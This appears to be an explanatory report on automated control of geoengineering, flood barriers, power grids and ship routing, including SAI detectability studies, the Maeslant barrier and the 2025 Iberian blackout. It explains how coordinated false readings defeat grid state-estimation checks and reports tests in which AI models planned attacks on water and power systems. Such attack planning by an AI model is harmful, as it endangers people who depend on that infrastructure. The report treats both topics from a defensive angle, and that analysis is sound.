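Suppose an established programme exerts a forcing of −1 W/m². Doubling one month's order by mistake would change this by about 0.08 W/m², roughly an eighth of the detection limit. Even a sustained shortfall of 30% would probably go undetected in the first year. Scientists can calculate the forcing sooner from measurements of the particle layer, but the result depends on droplet size, which varies with local conditions, as *From Particles to Policy* (2026) explains. The paper also proposes tagging particles, because mixing in the stratosphere leaves no simple way to trace who released them.

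The 2022 eruption of the Hunga volcano in the South Pacific shows that instruments can track a change in the atmosphere even when its effect on surface temperature is too small to detect. Satellites, balloons and ground stations followed the plume from minutes after the eruption, according to NOAA's *International Report Unveils the Global Atmospheric Impacts of the 2022 Hunga Volcano* (2025). The eruption added both reflective particles and a large amount of water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and early studies disagreed about whether the net effect was warming or cooling. NOAA now puts the net forcing at about −0.2 to −0.4 W/m² over the first two years. In model simulations, this cooled the surface by about 0.05°C, too little to distinguish from natural variability.

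### Regional climate

*Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (Petchetti and Visioni, 2026) examines how long it would take to tell apart strategies with the same global temperature target, based only on the climates they produce. It uses CESM2 simulations of five strategies that begin in 2035 and bring global warming down to 1.0°C over the first ten years. One strategy injects only at the equator. Three each inject at one pair of latitudes, either 15°, 30° or 60° North and South. The fifth uses several latitudes and the three-temperature feedback described earlier. The three simulations of each strategy differ only in their natural variability.

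The researchers reduced each simulated year to average temperature and precipitation for the globe and nine regions, plus average sea ice in the Arctic and Antarctic. They then trained logistic classifiers, which multiply each average by a weight, add up the results and convert the totals into a probability for each strategy. Each classifier was trained on two simulations of every strategy and tested on whether it could identify the strategy used in the third from a single year's averages. This gave 15 test cases for each calendar year, of which guessing would get three right on average.

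The classifier can score well in some years by chance, so the researchers shuffled the strategy labels 10,000 times and recorded the best accuracy each shuffled version reached in any year. They counted the strategies as distinguishable from the first of two consecutive years in which the real classifier beat the best accuracy of 80% of the shuffled versions. With all the global and regional averages, this happened in 2043, eight years after injections began. With regional averages alone it happened in 2045, and with global averages alone in 2049, 14 years after injections began. The best accuracy was 0.87, or 13 correct out of 15.

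Global temperature alone was nearly useless for telling the strategies apart. It never identified more than 6 of the 15 correctly, and the shuffled labels did at least as well 47% of the time. This is expected because feedback holds global temperature at the same target in every strategy. No single region did well either, and the best single measurement peaked at 0.60. The differences between strategies are small and spread over many places, so an operator who watches only a few summary numbers could miss a regional problem for a long time.

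Two earlier studies got faster answers, but to easier questions. Labe, Barnes and Hurrell trained a classifier to tell a world with SAI from one without it (*Identifying the regional emergence of climate patterns in the ARISE-SAI-1.5 simulations*, 2023). Dong, Barnes and Connolly trained neural networks to identify the latitude at which an uncoordinated programme was injecting aerosols (*Distinguishing between the Short-Term Climate Responses to Different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Latitudes*, 2025).

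| Study | Question | Main difference between the options | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labe and colleagues | Is SAI happening? | One world keeps warming and the other does not | Under a decade for temperature in most regions |
| Dong and colleagues | Which single latitude is in use? | Each latitude cools a different part of the world | About two years |
| Petchetti and Visioni | Which of five coordinated strategies is in use? | Regional side effects, with the same global temperature | 8 to 14 years |

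Labe and colleagues used the same climate model, emissions scenario and start date as Petchetti and Visioni, so the type of question probably explains much of the gap. Petchetti and Visioni's programmes also start gradually, whereas Dong and colleagues studied injections that ran continuously for two years. Petchetti and Visioni also used a stricter statistical test, and with only three simulations per strategy they may have missed weaker signals.

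The range of 8 to 14 years is uncertain. When the researchers relaxed a setting that keeps the classifier's weights small, the best version succeeded in 2039, and when they tightened it, in 2049. The classifier also judged each year separately. Pooling several years could average out some of the noise and perhaps give an answer sooner. But the classifiers learned from the same climate model that produced the test cases, and nobody can rerun the real climate under four other strategies to produce training data.

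A small programme would be particularly hard to check. The researchers tried the trained classifiers on simulations of the multi-latitude strategy with other temperature targets. For a 1.5°C target, which needs the least cooling, the average probability assigned to the correct strategy never rose above 0.41, whereas for a 0.5°C target it peaked at 0.70 to 0.91. A small programme is also the easiest to stop, so the evidence would become convincing only as the programme became harder to stop.

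Side effects on rainfall take even longer to detect. *Timescale for Detecting the Climate Response to Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering* compares a world held at 1.5°C by aerosol with a world at the same temperature that has less greenhouse gas instead. In its projections, the change in global precipitation exceeds typical natural variation after 11 years, but many local changes in temperature and rainfall still do not exceed it at the end of the century. Changes this hard to detect are small compared with ordinary variation, but a small, persistent loss of rain can still matter to a reservoir or an aquifer, and people harmed by a drought could not show whether the programme had contributed to it.

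### Predicting what should have happened

To judge an order, people have to compare the climate they measure with the one they would have expected. A full climate model is too slow to recalculate that expectation for every change of plan, so researchers build emulators. Farley, MacMartin and colleagues (2026), in *A Climate Intervention Dynamical Emulator (CIDER) for scenario space exploration*, describe one that runs on a laptop in a few seconds or less. It needs no neural network. It first calculates the optical depth of the aerosol layer by adding up what remains from every earlier month's injection:

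AOD(t) = Σ g(j)·q(t − j), where g(t) = β·e^(−(α + γq)t)

Here q is the injection rate, β sets how much haze an injection produces, and α sets how fast the haze fades. The last constant, γ, is included because doubling the injection less than doubles the haze. CIDER has separate values of these constants for each of seven latitudes.

A second formula turns the haze into a change in global temperature, with heat spreading slowly into the deep ocean much as in the box-diffusion model. CIDER then multiplies that change by a fixed map of where injection at that latitude cools most. It does the same for greenhouse warming and adds the eight maps together. It calculates precipitation the same way.

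The researchers fitted most of CIDER's constants to 35-year simulations in which a full climate model injected 12 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year at one latitude. They then tested CIDER on scenarios they had not used for fitting. In a multi-latitude programme with a 1.0°C target, its typical error in global temperature was 0.075°C, less than the natural year-to-year variation of 0.12°C. CIDER underestimated the cooling by 13% for a 1.5°C target and overestimated it by 8% for a 0.5°C target, because those programmes inject amounts further from the fitted 12 million tonnes.

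A harder test involved three uncoordinated programmes, one of which stopped abruptly in 2053. The researchers gave identical injections to CIDER and CESM2, and the results matched well for global temperature, Arctic temperature and global precipitation. CIDER made the north slightly too warm relative to the south. It does not simulate changes in the Atlantic overturning circulation, and it made errors over the North Atlantic in the multi-latitude scenario. It also does not represent how SAI would alter the seasons. An unexpected measurement in any of these areas might therefore reflect a fault in the emulator rather than a bad order.

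Checking only the final answer can be misleading. CIDER also reproduced the temperature of a multi-latitude programme in the British model UKESM1, but Farley and colleagues think it did so because its overestimate of the haze cancelled its underestimate of how much the climate responds to haze. They found this only because they could examine each step separately. They warn that replacing a step with machine learning could make such problems harder to find.

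All of this tests an emulator against a climate model, not against the Earth, and different climate models give different results. In *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM*, Brody, MacMartin and colleagues (2026) searched for the best injection latitudes separately in an American model, CESM, and a British one, UKESM. The best strategy used mainly low latitudes in CESM and mainly high latitudes in UKESM. A compromise strategy, injecting at 15° and 60° in both hemispheres, performed reasonably well in both models.

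Most of the disagreement came from how the two models respond to greenhouse gases rather than to aerosol, so better measurements of the particle layer would not settle it. Brody and colleagues expect the uncertainty to shrink during a deployment, but operators would have to learn much of what reduces it from years of regional temperatures, the slowest measurement in the chain.

### AI models on unfamiliar weather

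AI weather models learn mostly from records of past weather. A world with high carbon dioxide and a thick aerosol layer would be outside those records, and so are many of the storms that matter most to a flood barrier. *WIND* (2026) reports that when an unconstrained AI weather model is started in a warmer climate than it was trained on, its forecasts drift back towards the old climate. Such a model could make a cooling programme look more successful than it was, because the drift could be mistaken for cooling caused by the programme. *WIND* prevents the drift by holding the model to a chosen global average, but the user then has to supply that average, which a climate controller would want to predict.

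The evidence on AI forecasts of extreme weather in today's climate has become more favourable. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites earlier evaluations that found substantial shortcomings on record-breaking weather and severe tropical cyclones. It tests three newer models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, which produce a range of possible forecasts instead of a single one, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two models in operational use improved on a leading physics-based system by a larger percentage near cyclones than worldwide. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports a similar advantage for record heat.

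A heatwave that breaks a local record by a fraction of a degree may closely resemble hotter weather elsewhere in the training data, so it may not test a model on unfamiliar conditions. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a harder test of a model that generates rainstorms. Its researchers removed the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data, because a random split would have left similar extremes in both the training and test data. They still consider it an open question whether such models can produce events more extreme than any in their training data.

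There is even less evidence for SAI. *AI for Safe Climate Cooling* (Roesch, Bommer and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with machine learning, to solar geoengineering, but does not yet report results. Good cyclone forecasts do not supply the missing evidence, because a forecast a few days ahead depends little on whether the model gets a slow change in climate right.

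### False readings

Feedback can correct a wrong assumption about aerosol, but not errors in the temperature measurements it relies on. If the temperature record is 0.1°C too high, the controller will keep the real world 0.1°C too cold while its own data show that it is on target.

The usual protection against false readings is to compare sensors with one another. Power-grid operators calculate a *state estimate*, the condition of the whole network that best fits all the meter readings. The software flags any reading that disagrees with the others. This works well for a single broken meter, but someone who falsifies several readings together can defeat it.

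Suppose three stations, A, B and C, have an identical power line between each pair. In a standard approximation, the flow on a line is proportional to the difference in *voltage angle* (the timing of the alternating current) between its two ends. The flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C must therefore equal the flow from A to C. Suppose these flows are really 100, 160 and 260 megawatts, and the line from A to C can safely carry only 250. If its meter wrongly reads 200, the error is detectable because 100 + 160 is not 200. But if an attacker also changes the B-to-C reading to 100, the readings add up and hide the overload.

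Let z be the list of readings, x the true state of the network and H the matrix that predicts readings from a state, so that z = Hx plus small errors. The software finds the best estimate x̂ and raises an alarm if the mismatch, z − Hx̂, is too large. An attacker who adds Hc to the readings, for any false change c in the state, shifts the estimate to x̂ + c. The new mismatch is z + Hc − H(x̂ + c), which equals the old one, so the change does not trigger the alarm. The check tests only whether the readings fit some possible state of the grid, and the altered readings fit a false one. The attacker needs control of the right meters and a good knowledge of the network.

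An independent measurement makes the attack harder. Station C actually receives 160 + 260 = 420 megawatts, but the false readings imply 300, so a trusted meter on C's total consumption would expose them. One such meter is not enough, because an attacker who could alter all three line readings could report −20, 220 and 200, which satisfy the line check, add up to 420 at C and still hide the overload. If the operator can also trust the A-to-B reading of 100, the only solution that fits includes the true 260 on the overloaded line. In general, the trusted meters must be enough to determine the state of the grid by themselves.

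Meters are independent only if no single fault or intruder can corrupt them all. Two meters on one compromised network count as one, and so do two satellites that share a calibration error. Flight records, satellite measurements and balloon samples are a useful combination for measuring aerosol because they tend to fail in different ways. If the flight records show 10 million tonnes released a year and the aerosol layer is consistently a fifth thinner than that should produce, either the records or the assumptions about the particles need investigation.

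Learned controllers are also vulnerable to false data. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports that several studies by the laboratory of Saman Zonouz, a power system security researcher, have shown that false or manipulated data can trick AI systems. Zonouz argues that because nobody can build an AI system that never fails or comes under attack, the aim should be a grid that keeps operating safely when either happens.

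### AI-assisted attacks on power and water

AI is making such attacks easier to plan. Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten AI models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the tests included 2,520 attempts to build a complete plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded 36.2% of the time and the best American one 5.2%. Frenos did not name any of the ten models.

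These figures measure planning, not successful attacks on working plants. The models were given the background information, and an attacker would still need to get into the network and carry out the plan. Frenos sells security services, so it has an interest in the threat. However, its researchers used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said better tools might have improved the models' results.

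Thomas expects AI to be especially useful once an attacker is inside an industrial network, because the AI could spend a long time mapping the equipment and looking for weaknesses. That is much of the work needed to falsify readings consistently, although the Frenos results, as Sabin reports them, do not show that any model falsified readings this way. A clumsy attack can cause harm even if it fails, because unexpected traffic or commands can disrupt industrial equipment.

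## Automated decisions in flood barriers and power grids

Much of the infrastructure that attackers might target already runs in a closed loop. One of the best-documented examples is the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam, where a computer decides by itself when to close the channel between Europe's largest port and the North Sea.

### The Maeslant barrier

The Maeslant barrier has two floating gates, each 210 m wide and 22 m high, which normally rest in docks on either bank. To close it, the control system floods the docks so that the gates float, opens the dock doors, pushes the gates into the channel and fills them with water until they sink to the bottom. According to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it, the barrier closes when the forecast water level exceeds 3.0 m at Rotterdam or 2.9 m at Dordrecht, measured from a Dutch reference level close to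 average sea level.

A program called BOS, a Dutch abbreviation for "decision and support system", applies this rule. CGI, which describes building BOS, says the program takes readings from weather stations and buoys and recalculates the expected water levels every ten minutes. *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods* adds that BOS also uses weather forecasts, flood simulations and the barrier's current state. The rule has to use a forecast because preparing the barrier and clearing the channel take hours, and waiting for a measured level of 3.0 m would leave too little time.

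The designers chose a computer because they thought people were too unreliable. *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999) reports a failure analysis with an assumed human error rate of about one in a thousand for complex tasks like this one. Closing the barrier unnecessarily is also harmful because it stops shipping and blocks the Rhine's route to the sea, so the river could flood the land from behind.

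#### The closure of December 2023

The barrier first closed in 2007, and it closed again during a storm in January 2018, when, according to Dutch Water Sector, Rijkswaterstaat had lowered the threshold to 2.6 m. But Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, count every closure before December 2023 as either a test or the result of an intervention by the operator. The first fully automatic closure at the normal threshold came on 21 December 2023, 26 years after the barrier entered service. Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues (2024), in *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, give the times:

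| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:00 | BOS pages the operational team, with closure expected at 20:10 |
| 03:00 | The team is complete at all its posts |
| 12:10 | The port receives an advance warning |
| 16:30 | The port receives a request to stop traffic and has two hours to comply |
| 18:30 | Signals at the barrier turn red |
| 20:10 | The gates move into the channel |
| About 21:30 | Both gates are on the bottom |
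| About 05:00 | Shipping resumes |

The sea peaked at 3.13 m at the coast, while the water at Rotterdam, behind the barrier, reached only 2.44 m. The decision was close because the national forecasting centre had predicted that morning that the water at Rotterdam would reach exactly 3.00 m with the barrier open. Its forecasts for this storm along the Dutch coast ranged from 3 cm too low to 58 cm too high. Errors of this size can put a forecast on the wrong side of the threshold, so the decision is uncertain even when the threshold is precise. A false alarm would have stopped ships for about ten and a half hours.

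The team's job was to watch BOS and step in if it failed or seemed about to make a wrong decision, but they did not need to step in. The team was first paged 19 hours before the gates moved, so they had plenty of time to intervene even though nobody had to approve the closure.

The port, by contrast, cannot delay the closure by failing to reply. Goorden and colleagues first wrote a requirement that BOS wait for the port to confirm its message before raising the water in the docks, but experts on the barrier corrected them. If no confirmation arrives in time, BOS issues a warning and continues. This is sensible for a flood barrier, since a storm could easily cut communications, but it means the port has to clear the ships even if its reply is lost.

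#### How reliable is it?

According to Chaudron and colleagues, the designers required that BOS fail less than once in 10,000 times when closing the barrier and less than once in 100,000 times when opening it. The limit for opening is stricter because river water building up behind closed gates could destroy the whole barrier. Goorden and colleagues give the limit as once in 100,000 for both.

These limits apply only to the software, but the barrier also depends on pumps, valves, motors and a power supply. The original requirement for the whole barrier was at most one failure to close in 1,000 attempts and one failure to open in 10,000. Bijl (2006), in *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering*, reports that the barrier met neither. An outside review judged one failure to close in 100 attempts to be realistic after improvements. The change from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raised the water levels that dikes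 behind the barrier must withstand by up to about 20 cm.

According to Adviescollege ICT-toetsing (2023), a Dutch government body that reviews IT projects, the law now limits the chance of failing to close to one in 100 for the Maeslant barrier and one in 10 for the smaller Hartel barrier, which BOS also controls. If BOS met its own limit, it would account for at most a hundredth of the failures to close that the law allows.

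The software may now be a larger part of the risk. It is due for replacement, and Harold van Waveren, a senior flood-safety adviser at Rijkswaterstaat, called it the greatest risk in EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (2026). In 2025 Rijkswaterstaat found that two of the six Dutch storm surge barriers did not meet their legal requirements, though the article does not name them. Van Waveren also said that staff can bypass the software and close a barrier by hand. The original analysis considered people too unreliable to be in charge, but a person who fails once in a thousand times is still a valuable backup for a machine that may fail once in a hundred.

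The barrier closes too rarely for experience alone to confirm any of these figures. By the rule of thumb given earlier, engineers would need about 300 closures without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. The barrier has one test closure a year, and van den Brink and de Goederen, in *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier*, estimate an average of one storm closure every ten years. At these rates, 300 closures would take about 270 years. More frequent tests would be expensive, since one annual test stopped shipping for over 15 hours, according to WOS's *Maeslantkering sluit zaterdag en legt scheepvaart tijdelijk stil*. Rijkswaterstaat therefore calculates the risk from a model of the barrier and uses the results to decide which parts to test, repair or replace.

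#### What the mathematics covered

The builders of BOS used *formal methods*, which describe software in mathematical notation so that people or programs can check it rigorously. They wrote about 20,000 lines of formal specification for 450,000 lines of code. They modelled communication between parts of the system in the language Promela, whose checking tool found significant errors in early designs, and described the system's functions in the notation Z. Writing the specification exposed more errors than the later checks on it. Chaudron and colleagues acknowledge that they did not completely prove a single line of code correct.

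According to Goorden and colleagues, the module that contains the rules for when and how to operate the barrier had no formal specification. They have since modelled part of it using 95 formal requirements. This was difficult largely because the old documents listed steps in order without explaining why, so the researchers had to ask experts which steps actually depended on each other.

BOS passes its decisions to a second program, BesW, which runs the pumps, valves and dock doors. Beers, Booy and colleagues (2025), in *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system*, built a formal model of all of BesW's behaviour, with about 500 trillion possible states, and checked 40 properties. Of these, 36 held immediately and three held after rewording, including one that experts had deliberately made false to test the method. The remaining property came from an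 outdated document. The modelling also revealed a fault in the official design of BesW, which runs only when it is badly needed. If some pumps fail, BesW can switch on more pumps than the power supply allows. The proofs do not cover every case, because the researchers used a limited set of water levels and left out some combinations of failed pumps and valves.

### Power grids: orders within seconds

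On a power grid there may be no time for a person to intervene. Generators and consumers must stay in balance from moment to moment. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators make up the difference from the energy of their own rotation, so they slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal value, which is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe. The initial rate of fall is

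df/dt = −f₀·ΔP / (2·H·S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power, S is the combined capacity of the generators still running and H is the number of seconds for which their rotation could supply full output.

Suppose a grid cut off from its neighbours loses 3,000 MW, with 30,000 MW of generators still running and H equal to 4 seconds. The frequency then falls by 50 × 3,000 ÷ (2 × 4 × 30,000), or about 0.6 Hz per second. Without any response, it would reach 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds and 47.5 Hz in 4 seconds. At around 47.5 Hz, power stations may disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse. An operator would have almost no time to act. Solar panels and batteries do not rotate, so a grid that relies on them has less energy stored in rotating machines, and its frequency can fall faster unless their electronics respond quickly.

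#### Load shedding

Automatic load shedding cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid. It works in steps:

1. Relays in substations measure the local frequency continuously. They do not need instructions from a control room.
2. When the frequency drops below a relay's threshold, the relay opens a circuit breaker and disconnects a group of customers. European rules allow the relay at most 150 milliseconds to act.
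3. If the frequency continues to fall, relays with lower thresholds disconnect more customers.
4. Once supply and demand balance, the frequency stops falling. Operators reconnect customers later, when enough generation is available.

In continental Europe, the first compulsory step is at 49 Hz and the last is at 48 Hz. There must be at least six steps, each covering at most 10% of demand and together covering roughly 45%. In the example above, if demand is 30,000 MW, a first step of 5% would cut 1,500 MW of demand and halve the shortage, and a second step of the same size would eliminate the rest of the shortage.

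Engineers choose the thresholds and step sizes by simulating many possible failures. Steps that are too small may not stop the frequency from falling, while steps that are too large leave more generation than demand and push the frequency above normal. The right settings also change over time. A district with many rooftop solar panels may supply power to the grid at midday, so disconnecting it then would increase the shortage.

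Technicians test a relay by feeding it an artificial signal and checking that it responds at the right frequency and speed. This doesn't cut anyone off, but it tests only one relay. Testing the whole scheme would mean disconnecting half a country, so the evidence that the steps work together comes from simulations and real emergencies.

#### Special protection schemes

Load shedding starts only after the frequency falls, whereas a *special protection scheme* responds to a particular event that engineers have studied in advance. For example, if two lines carry power from a group of generators and one fails, the other may overload or the generators may fall out of step with the rest of the grid. The scheme detects the open breaker, looks up the response for the current power flow and disconnects enough generators to prevent this, often within a few tenths of a second.

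After a statewide blackout in 2016, South Australia built a three-stage scheme that detects signs that the state is about to lose its main power link to neighbouring Victoria. The scheme first signals batteries to inject power, then disconnects some customers, and finally disconnects the link if the two states' grids can no longer stay synchronised.

These schemes can do harm by acting when they should not. The North American standard requires planners to examine this possibility as well as the failure of a component. It also requires them to re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years, because the right response depends on the layout of the grid, which changes as companies build lines and power stations. Schemes must have a functional test at least every six years, or every twelve if their failure would have limited effects.

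### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

In the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal, automatic protection worked as designed, but the emergency was not the kind it was designed for. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, published a factual report in October 2025 and called the blackout the first known in Europe to result from cascading overvoltage.

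Power flows and voltages had already oscillated twice, from 12:03 to 12:07 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators reduced Spain's exports to France, connected more lines and changed how a direct-current link to France worked. These measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage.

The final collapse took less than half a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
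| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | More solar and wind plants disconnect, bringing the loss to about 2,000 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:19–12:33:22 | Automatic load shedding operates |
| 12:33:21 | Protection opens the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The Iberian grid has collapsed |

The cascade started with *reactive power*, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, as the rules then required, and did not absorb more when the voltage rose. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

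The relays protected individual plants from high voltage but raised it further for the others. The Spanish government's inquiry, published in June 2025, concluded that some plants had disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed this. It also found that several conventional power stations had absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and that the operator had scheduled too few such stations that day.

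Load shedding could not stop the collapse. It reacts to low frequency, and the frequency fell only after the overvoltage had disconnected a large amount of generation. Disconnecting customers also tends to raise the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. The relays therefore applied the standard remedy for a power shortage while the overvoltage was getting worse. This was mainly a failure of validation, because the scheme met a specification that did not fit the emergency.

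The protection on the French border was more successful. It separated the two grids within about two seconds of the loss of synchronism, which kept the collapse from spreading through the rest of Europe. Portugal's operator restored its transmission grid shortly after midnight, and Spain's by about 04:00.

### AI in grid control rooms

None of this protection depends on machine learning. AI's most established role in grid operation is forecasting. For example, the control room of Britain's system operator uses machine-learning forecasts of solar output from the non-profit Open Climate Fix. A bad forecast can lead operators to hold too little reserve, but it does not directly open a breaker.

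Software also runs many grid batteries in closed-loop operation. Tesla's Autobidder uses forecasts and optimisation to decide when a battery should buy or sell electricity, then dispatches the battery. This is a much smaller responsibility than running a transmission grid, because the software controls only one owner's equipment, within limits set by the battery's own controls and the market operator.

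*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (2020) describes the best-known pilot on a transmission grid, in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. Diao, Shi and colleagues trained a neural network to keep voltages within limits and reduce losses. They installed a prototype in the provincial control centre, where it exchanged data with the main control software every five minutes. Connecting the neural network to live data was a step beyond simulation, but it is not evidence that the neural network could be trusted to run the grid unattended.

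Other projects are at an earlier stage. The European Union is funding AI4REALNET, a research project on AI assistants for people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. In 2025 PJM, which operates the largest grid in the United States, announced a partnership with Google to process applications from new power stations faster. The partnership covers planning and gives the software no control over the grid.

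#### Learned controllers in simulation

Most research on learned grid controllers uses a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, started by the French operator RTE. A controller manages a simulated grid in five-minute steps while demand changes and lines fail. It can change the output of power stations, but this costs money. It can also reconnect lines within a substation to reroute power, which is almost free. There are far too many possible combinations to check in the time available, so learning might help.

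Dorfer and colleagues won the 2022 competition with a method based on AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. They report in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) that rerouting power this way cut the average change in output required of power stations by 60%, which would be a large saving on a real grid.

The result provides little evidence about emergencies like the one in Spain. The simulator calculates a steady state for every five-minute step, so it does not reproduce the fast changes in voltage and frequency that brought down the Iberian grid in 27 seconds. Successful entries also tend to combine the neural network with ordinary rules. A typical entry does nothing until a line is close to its limit, then simulates several of the network's suggestions before choosing one. The rules and the simulator are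 therefore partly responsible for keeping the grid running.

### Fixed rules and learned controllers

A technician can test a 49 Hz relay by feeding it signals just above and just below 49 Hz. If it responds correctly to both, the technician has good reason to expect it to respond correctly at 48.7 Hz too, because its specification describes a single threshold. But a neural network with thousands of inputs may choose well in two similar situations and badly in a third that lies between them, so each test supports a narrower conclusion.

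Fixed rules are also easier to change safely. In 2018 Rijkswaterstaat lowered the forecast water level that triggers closure from 3.0 m to 2.6 m, and the effect on the barrier was easy to predict. Retraining a neural network to be more cautious about floods could also change its behaviour in unrelated situations, so engineers would have to repeat most of their tests.

A fixed rule can fail in an emergency its designers did not anticipate. Load shedding in Spain followed its rule but did not help. A learned controller trained on realistic voltage collapses might have found a better response, such as ordering plants to absorb more reactive power several minutes earlier. That is a reason to study learned controllers, but the training simulator would have to include this kind of collapse, and its builders can overlook an emergency as easily as rule designers can.

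A fixed rule can also become hard to understand over time. After thirty years, Rijkswaterstaat struggles to find companies that can read the barrier's original specification, and some of the reasons behind its steps survived only in experts' memories. A trained network, like the learned aerosol controllers described earlier, would be hard to understand from the first day.

The two approaches can also be combined by applying a fixed rule to a learned forecast. If Rijkswaterstaat replaced the flood simulations in BOS with an AI model, the 3.0 m threshold would remain simple, but the decision to close would depend on how well the model predicted a storm surge that occurs in Rotterdam about once in ten years. Testing the threshold would not measure the accuracy of that prediction.

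## Automated orders to reroute ships and aircraft

Routing software for ships and aircraft also applies a fixed calculation to forecasts, some of which machine learning models now produce. The software mostly just recommends routes.

### How the software chooses a route

The software covers the map with a grid of points and treats a voyage as a chain of short legs between neighbouring points. It discards legs that are too shallow or too rough for the ship. For the rest, it uses forecasts of wind, waves and currents to estimate what each leg would cost, then looks for the chain with the lowest total:

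cost = fuel + ship's time + charges + penalty for arriving late + expected loss from hazards

A large grid contains far too many routes to compare one by one. *Dijkstra's algorithm*, a standard method, works outwards from the starting point and keeps only the best way to reach each point at a given time, since a worse way could not be part of the best route. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes airline software that works this way.

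Suppose the route through a strait is 1,000 nautical miles long and the way around it is 1,600. At 14 knots, the detour takes another 1.8 days. If fuel and the ship's time cost $44,000 a day, the detour adds about $79,000. If an attack in the strait would cost $10 million, the detour is cheaper when the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.8%. A security report that raises the estimate from 0.7% to 0.9% therefore reverses the recommendation for every similar ship whose software uses the report. Putting a price on an attack is questionable when the crew could die, so a company might prefer to rule out the strait above a fixed level of risk.

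### Who can give the order

A recommendation becomes an order when someone with authority over the ship adopts it, usually the company that operates the ship or a charterer who has hired it. The master (the captain) then carries it out. Near ports and in narrow channels, a vessel traffic service on shore can also instruct ships. It normally specifies a result, such as staying clear of an area, and leaves the steering to those on board.

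A coastal state can close its ports and regulate traffic in its own waters. But under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it cannot suspend passage through straits used for international navigation, and it can set traffic lanes there only after the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has adopted them. So no single authority could normally order every ship bound for such a strait to go around it. Dozens of companies would each order their own ships to reroute, perhaps on the advice of the same software.

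The 2026 Strait of Hormuz crisis shows how little an international body can order. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) contains a 21 May resolution on attacks on shipping, which it attributes to Iran. By then the attacks had stranded more than 1,500 vessels and around 20,000 seafarers. The committee voted 59 to 2, with 33 abstentions, to ask states to support an evacuation through the existing traffic lanes when it was safe, but it did not order any ship to move. Routing software could not have helped the ships already inside the Gulf, because they had no other way out. Waiting is usually safe for a ship, but the resolution also had to urge states to supply the stranded ships with water, food and fuel.

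#### The master's authority

A ship's master can depart from instructions for safety. Regulation V/34-1 of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), as quoted by shipinspection.eu, bars the owner, the charterer, the operating company and "any other person" from preventing or restricting any decision that, in the master's professional judgment, is necessary to protect lives at sea and the marine environment. "Any other person" is broad enough to include whoever runs a routing system. *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* put a similar rule into British law and apply it to foreign ships in UK waters.

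This authority is most useful against hazards that the master can see. A master can judge whether the waves are too high for the ship, but cannot easily check a security report or a forecast of congestion a thousand miles away. The SOLAS rule protects only decisions about safety and the environment, so it does not entitle a master to refuse a route that is merely slow or expensive.

### The code for autonomous ships

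On some ships the master may no longer be on board. In May 2026 the IMO adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code, which took effect on 1 July. It covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, including ships that still carry a crew. The Code is voluntary for now, but Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. A working group due to meet in December 2026 will plan how to gather experience with the voluntary version. The IMO noted that few ships so far operate with no crew or entirely by remote control, although more are passing tests, according to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances*.

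Under the Code, one human master is responsible for the ship at any time, whatever the software is doing. The master may work from a remote operations centre on shore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Software may draft the voyage plan, but the navigation system should not be able to use or change the plan until the master has checked and approved it. The Code allows software to avoid collisions without human intervention, under the same rules of navigation as other ships, but an order to avoid a whole strait would still need the master's approval.

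For remote control, the Code sets these conditions:

- Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, and displays on the ship and at the centre should show which one it is.
- A master who takes over command should have enough time to understand the situation before becoming responsible.
- The override should be simple, take effect immediately and be independent of the system it overrides.
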